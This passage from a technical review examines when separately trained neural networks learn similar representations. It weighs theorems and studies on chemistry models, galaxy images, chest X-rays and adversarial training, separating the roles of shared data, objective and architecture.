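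An invertible linear map can do more than rotate the vectors, so it can change which inputs count as similar. In the earlier example, a learner gives a cat the vector (1, 0), a kitten (0.96, 0.28) and a truck (0, 1). If we multiply the second number in every *f*(*x*) by 10 and divide the second number in every *g*(*y*) by 10, the products *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) stay the same, and so do all the predictions. But the kitten's vector is now (0.96, 2.8) and the truck's is (0, 10). If similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, the kitten's similarity to the cat drops from 0.96 to 0.32, while its similarity to the truck rises from 0.28 to 0.95. The old and new networks are equivalent under the theorem, even though the kitten is more similar to the cat in the old network and to the truck in the new one.

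The theorem also applies whether or not the predictions are correct. If two networks in this family make all the same mistakes with the same confidence, their representations are still linearly related. So once a researcher knows that two of these networks predict alike on every input, she learns nothing more about birds by finding a linear map between their representations. Any evidence she has about birds comes from the predictions, which reflect the data distribution and the choice of what the networks had to predict.

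### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and further training. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equivalent representations.

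The two networks' predictions are compared using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each input, this is the average, over possible answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first network's probability to the second's, weighted by the first network's probabilities. Answers to which the first network assigns very low probability therefore contribute little to the average.

Nielsen and colleagues use this in their proof. A network might recognise ten kinds of object and give each kind its own direction around a circle, so that a picture's vector points close to the direction for its kind. A second network might use the same ten directions but assign them to the kinds in a different order. Lengthening the answer vectors *g*(*y*) in both networks makes each more confident in the correct answer, so their predictions converge. But the order around the circle still differs, and for some orders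 no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair, lengthening the answer vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between the networks' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 if the representations were linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

They found something similar in classifiers that represented each image with only two numbers and were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

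This is weaker support for the theorem than it may seem, because the two classifiers' predictions were not nearly equal. Their divergence was about 1.1, higher than for the simulated pair with the shortest answer vectors. Most classifiers also use many more than two numbers, which leaves room to put trucks near several other kinds at once. But the example does show that classifiers can perform equally well and still have different representations. Trucks and cars were neighbours in every run, perhaps because the classifiers often confused them and so never gave "car" a negligible probability for a truck.

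Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a stricter distance between predictions, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also counts disagreement about unlikely answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of dimensions in the representations. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two classifiers were about 1.55 apart, which is too far for the bound to be informative. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, although the theorem does not explain why.

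These results make agreement between real networks somewhat more informative, since networks can perform well without agreeing. If networks could have arranged the kinds in many ways but all arrange them the same way, the reason may be similarities in the pictures, but the training procedure may also favour that arrangement.

### Agreement produced by the optimiser

In *Proof of a perfect Platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang proved that the training procedure can make networks agree. They studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few examples for each adjustment. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. Most of the weights that would fit the data equally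 well do not produce this agreement, so a good fit cannot explain it.

A network with only two weights shows how this can happen. Its hidden representation is *w*₁*x* and its output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*. Suppose the data are fitted best when the product of the weights is 4. Then (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 2) are equally good. After each example, gradient descent subtracts η*gw*₂ from *w*₁ and η*gw*₁ from *w*₂, where η is the step size and *g* is how steeply the error on that example rises with the product. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

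new (*w*₁² − *w*₂²) = (1 − η²*g*²) × old (*w*₁² − *w*₂²)

As long as the steps are small, each one shrinks the difference between the squares. Real examples are noisy, so *g* is rarely zero even when the product is right on average. If η is 0.1 and *g* is about 1 or −1 at each step, 1,000 steps multiply the difference by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Networks that start at (1, 4) and (4, 1) will therefore both end up near (2, 2), with nearly the same hidden representation. If the steps were infinitely small, the difference would not shrink, and each network's final weights would depend on where it started.

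With one hidden number, this process sets only the scale of the representation. In a larger network, a similar process can determine how much weight some directions get relative to others, and therefore which inputs the network represents as similar. In the kitten example, it could determine which of two representations the network learns, even though both make exactly the same predictions.

The agreement in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem is partly evidence about the data, since the data determine the relation the networks have to learn. But the optimiser, not the data, determines how each network represents that relation, so agreement in how they represent it is evidence about the training method. The networks in their model are trained on different data, but each network's data are the same underlying inputs transformed by its own fixed matrix, so the theorem does not cover learners trained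 on unrelated inputs.

Real networks are not linear, and Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways the agreement can break down. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the agreement between large modern networks comes from the optimiser. But it does give a definite mechanism by which the shared structure could come from the algorithms that produce the embeddings, a possibility Ramidi and Scharp raise. Adding more networks trained by gradient descent to a comparison would not rule out this explanation.

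### Learners that act on their surroundings

The learners discussed so far only receive data. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, published in August 2026, considers learners that can also act. A *transducer* is a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state, according to fixed probabilities. Its *interface* specifies how likely each sequence of outputs is, given each sequence of actions. If a learner's model of its surroundings is a transducer, learners with the same interface might contain the same transducer.

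Suppose an environment alternates between 0 and 1 while the learner chooses "continue", and freezes for a step when it chooses "stay". A machine with two states can reproduce this, and so can a machine with four that passes through two copies of each state. Merging the copies turns the larger machine into the smaller one. If every machine with a given interface could be reduced in this way to the same smallest machine, they would all share that machine's structure.

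This can fail completely for ordinary transducers. The paper gives a simple interface with no machine to which all the others can be reduced, even if the reduction may introduce any error below the maximum.

For linear transducers, whose states are vectors and which may use negative "probabilities" internally, the smallest transducer for each interface is unique up to an invertible linear map, much as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. The new result extends this to interfaces that differ slightly. If two interfaces are close enough, and the first can be reproduced with finitely many dimensions, the smallest transducer for the second maps onto the smallest transducer for the first with an error at most proportional to the distance between the interfaces.

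A transducer is *predictive* if its hidden state gives no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs provide. Predictive transducers also have a unique smallest machine for each interface, but that machine can be unstable. Two interfaces can be arbitrarily close even though every map between their smallest machines has a large error. This happens when the interfaces differ sharply after a very rare history. That history barely affects the usual distance between the interfaces but still needs its own states. The smallest machines are stable if the distance compares predictions after every possible history, however rare, and the states of the target machine are clearly distinct. Nielsen and colleagues had to make a similar change, giving more weight to unlikely answers. In both settings, learners that predict almost equally well on average may still represent rare cases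 very differently.

The agreement these theorems predict is evidence about the interface, which is the data distribution for a learner that can act. This distribution can reveal more about the world than a fixed set of photographs can. For example, a learner that could move birds from the mountains to the coast would find that the snow disappeared while the plumage stayed the same. But the interface still depends on which actions the learner can take and what its sensors can detect, and the theorems compare only learners that share both.

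Applying the results to neural networks also assumes that the networks contain such machines. Experiments have found predictive states in the internal activity of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but none has yet found a linear transducer there. The stability result for linear transducers also covers only the smallest machines, and it does not show that training produces them. If gradient descent favours small machines, some of the agreement between networks is again due to the training method.

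## Varying the sensors and the training data

The theorems about transducers cover only learners that share an interface. To find out which agreements reflect more than a common source of data, researchers have to change the data. They can give two learners different photographs from one collection, photographs from separate collections, or recordings from different instruments. Each change removes only some of the shared influences.

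### Controlling how much two learners share

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied how much else the two had in common. In one experiment, both networks learned the same classes of image. A fraction α of the images in each class went to both networks, and each remaining image went to only one, with α ranging from 0 (no images in common) to 1 (identical training sets).

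In another experiment, each network learned a fixed number of classes, and α was the fraction of classes that both learned. Networks with more classes in common also had more images in common, so Li and colleagues devised a third experiment to separate the two. They made a large set of images, each combining a shape, a digit and a colour, and gave all of them to both networks, varying how much the networks' labels overlapped. With the least overlap, one network had to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each had to name two attributes, one of which was the same for both. At the highest level, both had to name all three, choosing among 800 combinations.

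Li and colleagues measured similarity mainly with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' kernels over all pairs of inputs and equals 1 if they match apart from scale. Similarity rose with overlap in nearly every experiment, both for image classifiers and for small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. The pattern usually held for test inputs unlike the training data.

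| What the two networks increasingly shared | What stayed the same | Mutual information between overlap and similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Training images or text | Classes, or kind of text | 0.360 |
| Labels | Images | 0.566 |
| Classes, together with their images | Number of classes | 0.747 |

The last column gives the mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how well the overlap predicts the similarity. It depends on how consistently similarity changes with overlap, not on how much it changes. It would be just as high if CKA rose by exactly 0.01 at every step as if it rose by exactly 0.1. The figure for labels also comes from a different set of images, so the table does not establish that sharing labels matters more than sharing images.

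Still, the experiment with labels is the most instructive of the three. Every kind of network in it averaged at least 98.5 per cent accuracy, so failure to learn does not explain why some pairs had low similarity. Those pairs had learned different classification tasks from the same images. A shared objective can therefore increase agreement even when the data stay fixed, as it did for the bird learners that had to predict one ornithologist's species names.

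The main exception involved CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. On familiar images, networks with fewer classes in common were more similar. Li and colleagues suggest that networks with more classes in common spread their representations more widely, which makes the differences larger. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all of a network's vectors by ten doesn't change its CKA score. The test images may be responsible. They came from classes that both networks had learned, so pairs with little overlap had fewer classes to sort, and networks can agree more easily on a few groups than on many.

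Two networks trained on different images can still have training data from the same source. The pictures in CIFAR-10, which Li and colleagues also used, come from a collection that researchers gathered by typing English nouns into image search engines. If someone splits CIFAR-10 in half, both halves still reflect the same nouns, search engines and photographers' habits. The experiment shows how much sharing particular images adds to agreement, but it doesn't test the effect of sharing a source.

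Large language models often share both. Li and colleagues point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as well as from Wikipedia and books. Their own networks were too small and too similar in architecture to show how much of the agreement between large language models comes from this overlap.

### Molecules as text and as coordinates

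In chemistry, models can receive inputs that differ more than two halves of a photograph collection do. A chemist can describe ethanol by the string "CCO", in a notation called SMILES, or by the positions of its nine atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take strings and others take atomic positions. Most of the models that take positions learned to predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms.

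The effective number of models is much smaller than 59. The list includes a random baseline, and three language models appear three times each with different prompts. Another 19 entries belong to two families, EquiformerV2 and Orb V3.

On QM9, a collection of small molecules, models that receive strings agreed with models that receive atomic positions. Their agreement scores were lower than those between two models with the same kind of input, but higher than the best scores between language and vision models in Huh and colleagues' work. Edamadaka and colleagues explain this well by noting that the molecules in QM9 are close to their most stable shapes, so a string that records which atoms are bonded to each other nearly determines where the atoms are. The two kinds of input therefore come close to the one-to-one sensors in Huh and colleagues' theorem. Agreement between sequence models and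 structure models was nearly twice as strong for proteins, whose sequence of building blocks largely determines how they fold.

Nearly all the energy models learned from energies that computers had calculated with the same approximation to quantum mechanics, PBE. PBE largely misses the weak attraction that holds the layers of graphite together, for example, so twenty energy models could agree about graphite because they had all learned the same mistake. The string models had not learned from these energies, so an error in PBE is unlikely to explain why they agree with the energy models. But the string models had learned from catalogues of compounds that chemists had made, studied or offered for sale, so human choices affected their data too.

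Energy models with smaller errors were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that models are approaching a common representation of physical reality. But the test materials came from OMat24, a dataset on which many of the models had trained. Training on OMat24 would reduce a model's errors on these materials and make it resemble other models trained on the same data, which could produce the trend. Shared data doesn't easily explain why, within model families, larger versions with the same training data were both more accurate and more similar to UMA Medium.

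Training data strongly influenced how models represented familiar materials. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same dataset than to another eSEN model trained on an older one. The models that performed worse on these materials had little in common with each other.

The pattern reversed on OMol25, a collection of larger and more varied molecules that most of the energy models had not trained on. Here the models clustered by architecture. Nearly all of them predicted the energies poorly, yet they represented the molecules in much the same way. Edamadaka and colleagues measured this similarity with information imbalance, which takes each molecule's nearest neighbour in one representation and checks how near it is in the other. For most pairs of models, nearest neighbours in either representation were also close in the other.

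Information imbalance can show that two models carry the same information, but not that they carry little, since two excellent models would also predict each other's neighbours. The poor energy predictions are the evidence that the models lacked information. If two models trained on crystals represented unfamiliar molecules only by their number of atoms, they would agree perfectly about which molecules are alike but miss everything else about the chemistry.

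Agreement of this kind is not evidence of a real category, because that inference assumes the methods work reasonably well, and here they do not. A researcher should therefore check that the learners can do something useful with a set of inputs, such as predict energies, before giving weight to their agreement about those inputs.

Accuracy does not guarantee agreement either. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of QM9 molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that its representation works only for a narrow range of molecules. The disagreement is weak evidence for this, because MACE-OFF was the only energy model trained on small molecules alone, while most of the others were trained on materials, so its training data may have been the most relevant. A broader set of chemical tests provides stronger evidence, since an Orb V3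 model did substantially better on them than MACE-OFF.

### The same galaxies through different telescopes

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested what their models could do with the inputs as well as whether the models agreed. They used 11 families of models and galaxies that several instruments had observed. The Hyper Suprime-Cam and the Legacy Survey photograph galaxies from the ground in visible light, and the James Webb Space Telescope photographs them from space in infrared. DESI records spectra, which show how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Only two of the families had learned mainly from astronomical data; the rest had learned mostly from everyday pictures or text and were not retrained on galaxies.

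Borrell and colleagues tested whether each model's representation held useful information about the galaxies. They used weighted sums of the numbers in the representation to estimate each galaxy's mass in stars, how fast it forms stars relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models generally gave better estimates, and models that did well with one telescope's images tended to do well with the other's.

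They then compared how each image model represented the same galaxies in images from two telescopes. For each galaxy, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets of representations, and subtracted the score for randomly shuffled galaxies. Models that estimated the physical properties better had more neighbours in common across the two telescopes. The trend also held when the second set of representations came from Specformer, a model that takes DESI spectra as input. CKA mostly showed no such trend.

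Comparing one model's representations of images from two telescopes varies the sensor but not the learner. It can rule out a fault in one telescope as the cause of a grouping, but not a peculiarity of the model. The images may also look alike, since a large spiral galaxy looks large and spiral through either ground telescope. Borrell and colleagues argue that raw pixel similarity can't explain the alignment, but this argument is much more convincing for spectra than for pairs of photographs.

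The comparison with spectra changes both the learner and the sensor. Its trend was about one-fourteenth as steep as in the comparison with Webb images, although the samples differed too much in size for the slopes to be strictly comparable. Borrell and colleagues conclude that shared physics must be responsible. A simpler possibility is that the models agree mainly about colour. Young, massive stars are hot and blue, so a galaxy's colour is evidence of how fast it forms stars, and its spectrum contains the same evidence. Agreement about colour would still be agreement about a real property of galaxies, but it would not show that the models had learned much astrophysics.

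A further experiment suggests that the physical properties contribute to the agreement. In 21 pairs of image models, Borrell and colleagues removed the directions they had used to estimate mass, star formation and redshift. Agreement fell in every pair, but it did not fall when they removed random directions.

Some of the shared structure came from which galaxies the telescopes could detect. In every model and for both telescopes, the direction that tracked mass was similar to the one that tracked redshift. Borrell and colleagues attribute this mainly to *Malmquist bias*, the tendency of surveys to miss faint, distant objects. Suppose galaxies with luminosities of 1, 4 and 16 are equally common at every distance, and a telescope detects a galaxy only if its luminosity divided by the square of its distance is at least 1. At distance 1, the telescope detects all three, with an average luminosity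 of 7. At distance 2, it misses the faintest, and the average rises to 10. At distance 4, it detects only the brightest, so the average is 16. The detected galaxies therefore show a correlation between distance and luminosity that doesn't exist in the full population.

An infrared telescope also misses faint, distant galaxies, so switching to one would not remove this correlation. The sample included only galaxies that both telescopes had detected clearly, which made the correlation stronger. Borrell and colleagues also fitted the two directions to catalogue values for the same galaxies. The correlation would therefore probably appear in almost any representation with some information about mass and distance, whatever the model had learned before.

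The DINOv3 models that Borrell and colleagues compared show how sharing a teacher can affect agreement. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate one large model. Larger imitators were more similar to that teacher and less similar to the other families, although their estimates of the physical properties were as good or better. Similarity rose with size in 62 per cent of 96 comparisons between smaller and larger models, and in 74 per cent of the comparisons that remained when DINOv3 was left out. Leaving it out makes sense, but Borrell and colleagues did so after seeing the results. The comparisons also reuse the same models, so they are weaker evidence than 96 independent trials.

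AstroPT, the one image model trained mainly on galaxies, was no more accurate than the general-purpose models' results would suggest, and it was no closer to the other models. This makes it less of a worry that the models agree because of human interest in particular kinds of galaxy. That interest can't explain agreement among models trained on everyday photographs, such as pictures of pets, which people take without thinking about star formation.

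### What people choose to photograph and describe

The worry is more serious for cats, trucks and species of bird. People photograph things that interest them and write about many of the same things. A vision model and a language model may therefore agree because both learned from what people chose to record, even if the models shared no training data.

Selection of this kind can create groups in the data that don't exist in the population. Suppose beak length in a population of 1,000 birds varies smoothly, with 250 short beaks, 250 long ones and 500 in between. A field guide describes a short-beaked kind and a long-beaked kind, so birdwatchers photograph nine in ten of the birds that fit either description and only one in ten of the rest. The collection then contains 225 short-beaked birds, 225 long-beaked ones and 50 in between, which reduces the share of intermediate birds from half to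 a tenth.

A vision model would probably find two groups in the birdwatchers' pictures. The birdwatchers also write descriptions of the birds they photograph, so a language model trained on the descriptions would find the same two groups. The models have different sensors, architectures and data, but everything they learned about beaks came through the same birdwatchers. Using a camera from another manufacturer would not remove this dependence, because the birdwatchers would photograph the same birds.

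People also design the sensors. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see, but ordinary cameras don't record them and people seldom write about them. A hundred models trained on photographs and text could therefore agree on how to group flowers but all lack information about a difference that matters to bees.

Defenders of convergence can reply that these are problems with narrow data, and that a learner with enough kinds of data would recover the structure of the world. Adding satellite images, medical scans and whale recordings would help with many biases, but it would not remove all human influence, since people decide which regions to scan and which frequencies to record. Human influence does not make a category unreal, however. People probably have a word for cats, and photograph them as cats, partly because cats differ from other animals. The selection argument shows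 that models would often agree about human categories whether or not those categories were natural, but not that the categories are unnatural.

### Why learners agree about dragons

Ramidi and Scharp point out that models agree even about dragons, which come entirely from human culture. They also object that Huh and colleagues treat all data as observations of events, although much writing, and many of the AI-generated pictures now on social media, do not record anything that happened.

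If a vision model and a language model are as likely to agree on a creature from popular stories as on a real one, the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who knew no zoology could not then use their agreement as evidence of whether dragons or deer exist.

Huh and colleagues' framework can represent this case, contrary to what Ramidi and Scharp say. Its events need not be physical, so "someone depicts a dragon" could be one, with stories and paintings as its observations. The models' agreement would then reflect something real, how people imagine dragons, and the models might accurately represent dragons, as people depict them, as more like snakes than trucks. But this defence gives up the stronger reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which agreement reveals what the world is like apart from human culture.

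Data from a different sensor could distinguish the two cases. For example, biologists use automatic cameras in forests to photograph whatever walks past. A learner trained only on those pictures would learn a category for deer but not for dragons. It would not learn one for whales either, so a missing category is informative only if the sensor could have detected the creature. The pictures are free of storytellers' influence, which would remain if another model were trained on different books and paintings.

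### Three partial safeguards

Shang, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) defended a version of the Platonic hypothesis in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* and directly addressed the problem of shared data. They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models. For each pair, they compressed and rescaled the representations, then used 10,000 matched items to find the rotation or reflection that best aligned the two models. They tested the match on 10,000 other items.

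Their measure compares *displacements*, the steps from one item to another. Suppose that, after rotation, model A puts a cat at (1, 0) and a truck at (0, 1), while model B puts the cat at (3, −2) and the truck at (2, −1). The truck's two vectors point in different directions, with a cosine of −0.45. But model B's arrangement is model A's shifted by (2, −2), so the step from the cat to the truck is (−1, 1) in both models, and the displacements have a cosine of 1.

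| Pair of models | Average displacement similarity, single items | Average displacement similarity, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| One of each | 0.31 | 0.49 |

These scores were higher than those for comparing each item's two vectors directly. Part of the difference comes from the method, because Shang and colleagues shifted each model's representations by its own average before comparing the vectors, and this shift cancels out of displacements.

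The higher scores for concepts show that models place these categories in similar relation to each other, but they can't show that the models would have drawn the same boundaries themselves. People had drawn the categories before the comparison began. Each concept was the average of many examples of one ImageNet class, such as dogs, and ImageNet takes its classes from a dictionary-like database of English.

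Shang and colleagues admit that complete independence of training data is "unattainable" for models of this size, but they offer three reasons to think that shared data do not fully explain their results. One is that vision models and language models also agree, though they have little training data in common. Some vision models learn from captions, but that doesn't seem to matter here. Similarity to a Llama language model was 0.306 for DINO, which learns from images alone, and 0.311 for CLIP, which learns from images with text.

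This is good evidence that the agreement does not come from particular files that both models were trained on. It is much weaker evidence against human selection as the source, because people who photograph dogs and people who write about them share many interests. The test items were also photographs that people had captioned. Scores are lowest between vision and language models, whose training data overlap least, and highest between language models, which draw on many of the same websites. Shared data would produce this pattern, but differences in what pictures and text can convey could also contribute to it.

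The next safeguard is to compare models trained on different data. CLIP learned from pictures and text on the web, and a smaller model called MAE learned from ImageNet by filling in hidden parts of photographs. Their similarity was 0.38, not far below the average of 0.45 for vision models. A large Llama model and a much smaller language model called Bloomz scored 0.61, compared with an average of 0.73. The lower scores can't be attributed to the data alone, because the models in each pair differ in size, and CLIP and MAE also differ in training objective.

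The agreement that remains cannot depend on any one collection, but the collections share a source. ImageNet's pictures also came from web searches, so both CLIP and MAE learned from photographs that people had chosen to put online. Shang and colleagues report that the choice of dataset made little difference when the objective was the same, but Edamadaka and colleagues found that it made a large difference for familiar materials. Perhaps large photograph collections resemble each other more than materials datasets do, in which case switching from one photograph collection to another is a mild test.

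The last safeguard is a comparison with untrained networks, whose displacement similarity was close to zero. Networks with the same wiring did not agree before training, so architecture alone can't explain the agreement. The agreement could still come from shared data, since the untrained networks had received none. Training changes the weights through the data, the objective and the optimiser together, so comparing networks before and after training can't separate their effects.

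Shang and colleagues say that how to separate shared data from shared structure in the world remains an open question. Researchers could make some progress by planting a false category in the data. They could tint a random half of a set of bird photographs and add a stock phrase to the descriptions of the same birds, then train a vision model on the photographs and a language model on the descriptions. If the two models agreed about the tinted birds as strongly as they agree about real species, researchers could not use that agreement to tell a real species from a category that people had put into both datasets.

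## Varying the objective and the architecture

A category planted in the data could mislead learners with any objective and any architecture. But learners can also agree because they share an objective or an architecture. To test for this, researchers have to vary the objective or the architecture while keeping the data fixed, which they can rarely do when comparing published models.

### The same X-rays, five objectives

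In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) trained small vision transformers on the same 121,135 chest X-rays. The networks had the same architecture and started from the weights of DINOv3, a model already trained on everyday photographs, so only the objective differed. For each objective, they trained three copies with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. They then took 2,500 X-rays of other patients and measured, for each X-ray, what share of its ten nearest neighbours was the same in two copies. Two unrelated networks would share 0.004 of these neighbours.

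| Objective | What the network learned to do | Share of neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Label supervision | Name 13 findings, such as fluid around the lungs | 0.062 |
| Masked image modelling | Fill in hidden patches | 0.411 |
| Self-distillation | Match the output of a slowly changing average of itself | 0.571 |
| Image–image contrastive | Pair up two altered versions of one X-ray | 0.606 |
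| Image–report contrastive | Match an X-ray with its written report | 0.653 |

Two label-supervised copies shared a smaller fraction of their neighbours than the average for two networks with different objectives (0.091). Poor training doesn't explain the low agreement, because label supervision gave the second-highest accuracy of the five objectives. Image–image contrastive learning gave the lowest accuracy but the second-highest agreement.

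The gap was smaller for images of tissue. Small label-supervised networks shared 0.273 of their neighbours, compared with at least 0.450 for the other objectives. For larger networks the gap nearly disappeared, with label supervision at 0.360 and the next lowest objective at 0.371.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that learning the same labels leaves networks less alike because labels fix only the directions that separate the labelled groups. Suppose two networks have to name the species of 2,500 birds, half of them mountain birds, and both separate the species perfectly. Every mountain bird's ten nearest neighbours will then be mountain birds in both networks. But if each network arranges the birds within a species arbitrarily, the two sets of neighbours will overlap by only 10/1,249 on average, or 0.008, which is twice the chance level, even though the networks agree completely about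 the species.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not test this explanation in the networks they trained, but another of their results is consistent with it. They fitted simple classifiers for the findings on one network and transferred them to another. The classifiers kept roughly 60 per cent of their above-chance performance between two label-supervised networks and about 53 per cent between two image–image contrastive networks, although the contrastive networks shared far more neighbours.

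So neither the low score under label supervision nor the high scores are evidence for or against the labelled categories. A network that fills in hidden patches has to represent much of what is in the picture, including any marks left by the scanner, and two such networks may agree because they both represent those marks.

### Untrained networks and known doses of agreement

The same study compared 18 public models, some medical and some general-purpose. On chest X-rays, pairs of models shared an average of 9.1% of their neighbours. An untrained network shared 3.6% with them, nine times the chance level, presumably because even random weights give similar vectors to images with similar pixels. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for judging what training added. For photographs of the retina, the confidence intervals for the trained models and the untrained network overlapped, so agreement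 there is weak evidence that the models had learned anything in common.

A low score could also mean that the measure misses real agreement. To check this, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues built pairs of artificial representations from a shared random part, multiplied by a "dose" between 0 and 1, and a private random part, multiplied by one minus the dose. With 500 items, the chance level was 0.020.

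| Dose of shared structure | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours in common | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.448 | 0.774 | 1.000 |

The score rises with the dose, but a dose of 0.2 barely raises it. Small networks trained on data mixed in the same way scored no higher than untrained ones at doses up to 0.4, and at least 0.455 at doses of 0.6 and above. A low score is therefore evidence against two models having mostly the same arrangement, but they could still share a modest amount of structure.

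The 18 models agreed more about some X-rays than others. The collection an X-ray came from explained 48 per cent of this variation on its own, while the medical findings explained 10 per cent. Part of the difference between collections comes from their size. The highest agreement, 0.334, was for a collection of children's X-rays that supplied only 38 of the 2,500 images. If two models grouped these X-rays together but ordered them at random, each image's ten neighbours would come from the other 37, and the overlap would average 10/37, or 0.27. The models may be responding to the children's small chests or to the equipment of the one hospital that supplied the images, and their agreement fits both explanations. The models' representations do contain information about equipment. In another collection, a simple classifier used them to identify the scanner's manufacturer 86 per cent of the time,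 against 32 per cent for always guessing the most common one.

### Whether agreement carries over to other images

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether models that are alike on one set of images are also alike on another. They compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, which included flowers, aircraft and medical scans. They calculated the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between datasets. The correlation averaged 0.76, so the ranking of pairs mostly stayed the same from one dataset to another, but with a good deal of variation.

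The objective made the most difference. Scores carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, and worst between models trained on labels and models trained on captioned pictures. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a model's representation to the categories it was taught, so it transfers less well to pictures of other things. If so, a comparison of label-trained networks on garden birds would poorly predict how they compare on seabirds.

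This result concerns how stable the scores are, not how high they are. The highest scores were between models trained on captioned pictures. The objective is also partly confounded with the training data in this collection, because only caption-trained models learned from the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, learned from labels.

Ciernik and colleagues also found an exception to Huh and colleagues' claim that better models are more alike. Many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations on ImageNet, though accurate models were similar on collections of a single kind of thing, such as flowers. They suggest that networks can succeed on varied pictures by using different features. For example, a network can recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, but it has fewer features to choose from when every picture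 shows a flower.

### Training against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training includes such pictures in the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. In 2022 Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed that networks trained this way learn much the same representation, whatever their architecture.

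Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the proposal with more datasets and measures. They compared networks with different architectures but the same training data and strength of adversarial training. On ImageNet, stronger adversarial training made the representations more alike by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure rose significantly. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as adversarial training got stronger.

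The final layer, which turns a representation into a prediction, seems to cause the disagreement. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer with a newly trained one, the predictions of most pairs of networks agreed more than before, and more than those of ordinary networks. Networks' representations can therefore agree strongly even when their predictions about the same pictures differ.

They also tested which features the networks used. They started with a picture of one thing, such as a dog, and adjusted it until a network represented it almost exactly like a picture of a fish. The adjusted picture contained mainly the fish features that this network relied on. Other networks agreed more about such pictures when their adversarial training had been stronger.

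Adversarial training makes it harder for a network to rely on faint pixel patterns, so it can help rule them out as the cause of agreement. It would not help rule out the snow behind the mountain birds, which is too conspicuous for slight changes to the image to remove.

### Changing the wiring

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained every objective at two network sizes, so their X-ray experiment allows a direct comparison between changing the architecture and changing the objective. Excluding label supervision, a small and a larger network with the same objective shared 0.354 to 0.497 of their neighbours, compared with 0.411 to 0.653 for two small networks with the same objective. Changing the objective instead reduced the figure to about 0.09. The objective clearly mattered more than size for these networks, but using a larger version of the same transformer is only a small change in architecture.

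*FlowGenesis* (2026) tests another mild change, using networks that adjust their own number of neurons during training. Networks that started at different sizes and learned to classify news articles had a CKA of about 0.82 and made the same prediction about 84.6 per cent of the time. Networks that differed only in their random seed were about as similar to each other. This result is partly to be expected, since the networks that started at different sizes ended up with similar numbers of neurons.

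A convolutional network slides the same small filters across a picture, whereas a transformer divides the picture into patches and combines information across them. Ciernik and colleagues found that their 64 models grouped by objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reports instead that architectural family is the main predictor of similarity. Its transformers formed a tight cluster even though some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from pictures alone, so a shared objective can't explain the cluster. Shared weights may explain some of it, since one of the transformers, LLaVA, takes its vision network from another, CLIP. Neither comparison held the training data fixed, so the conflict remains unresolved.

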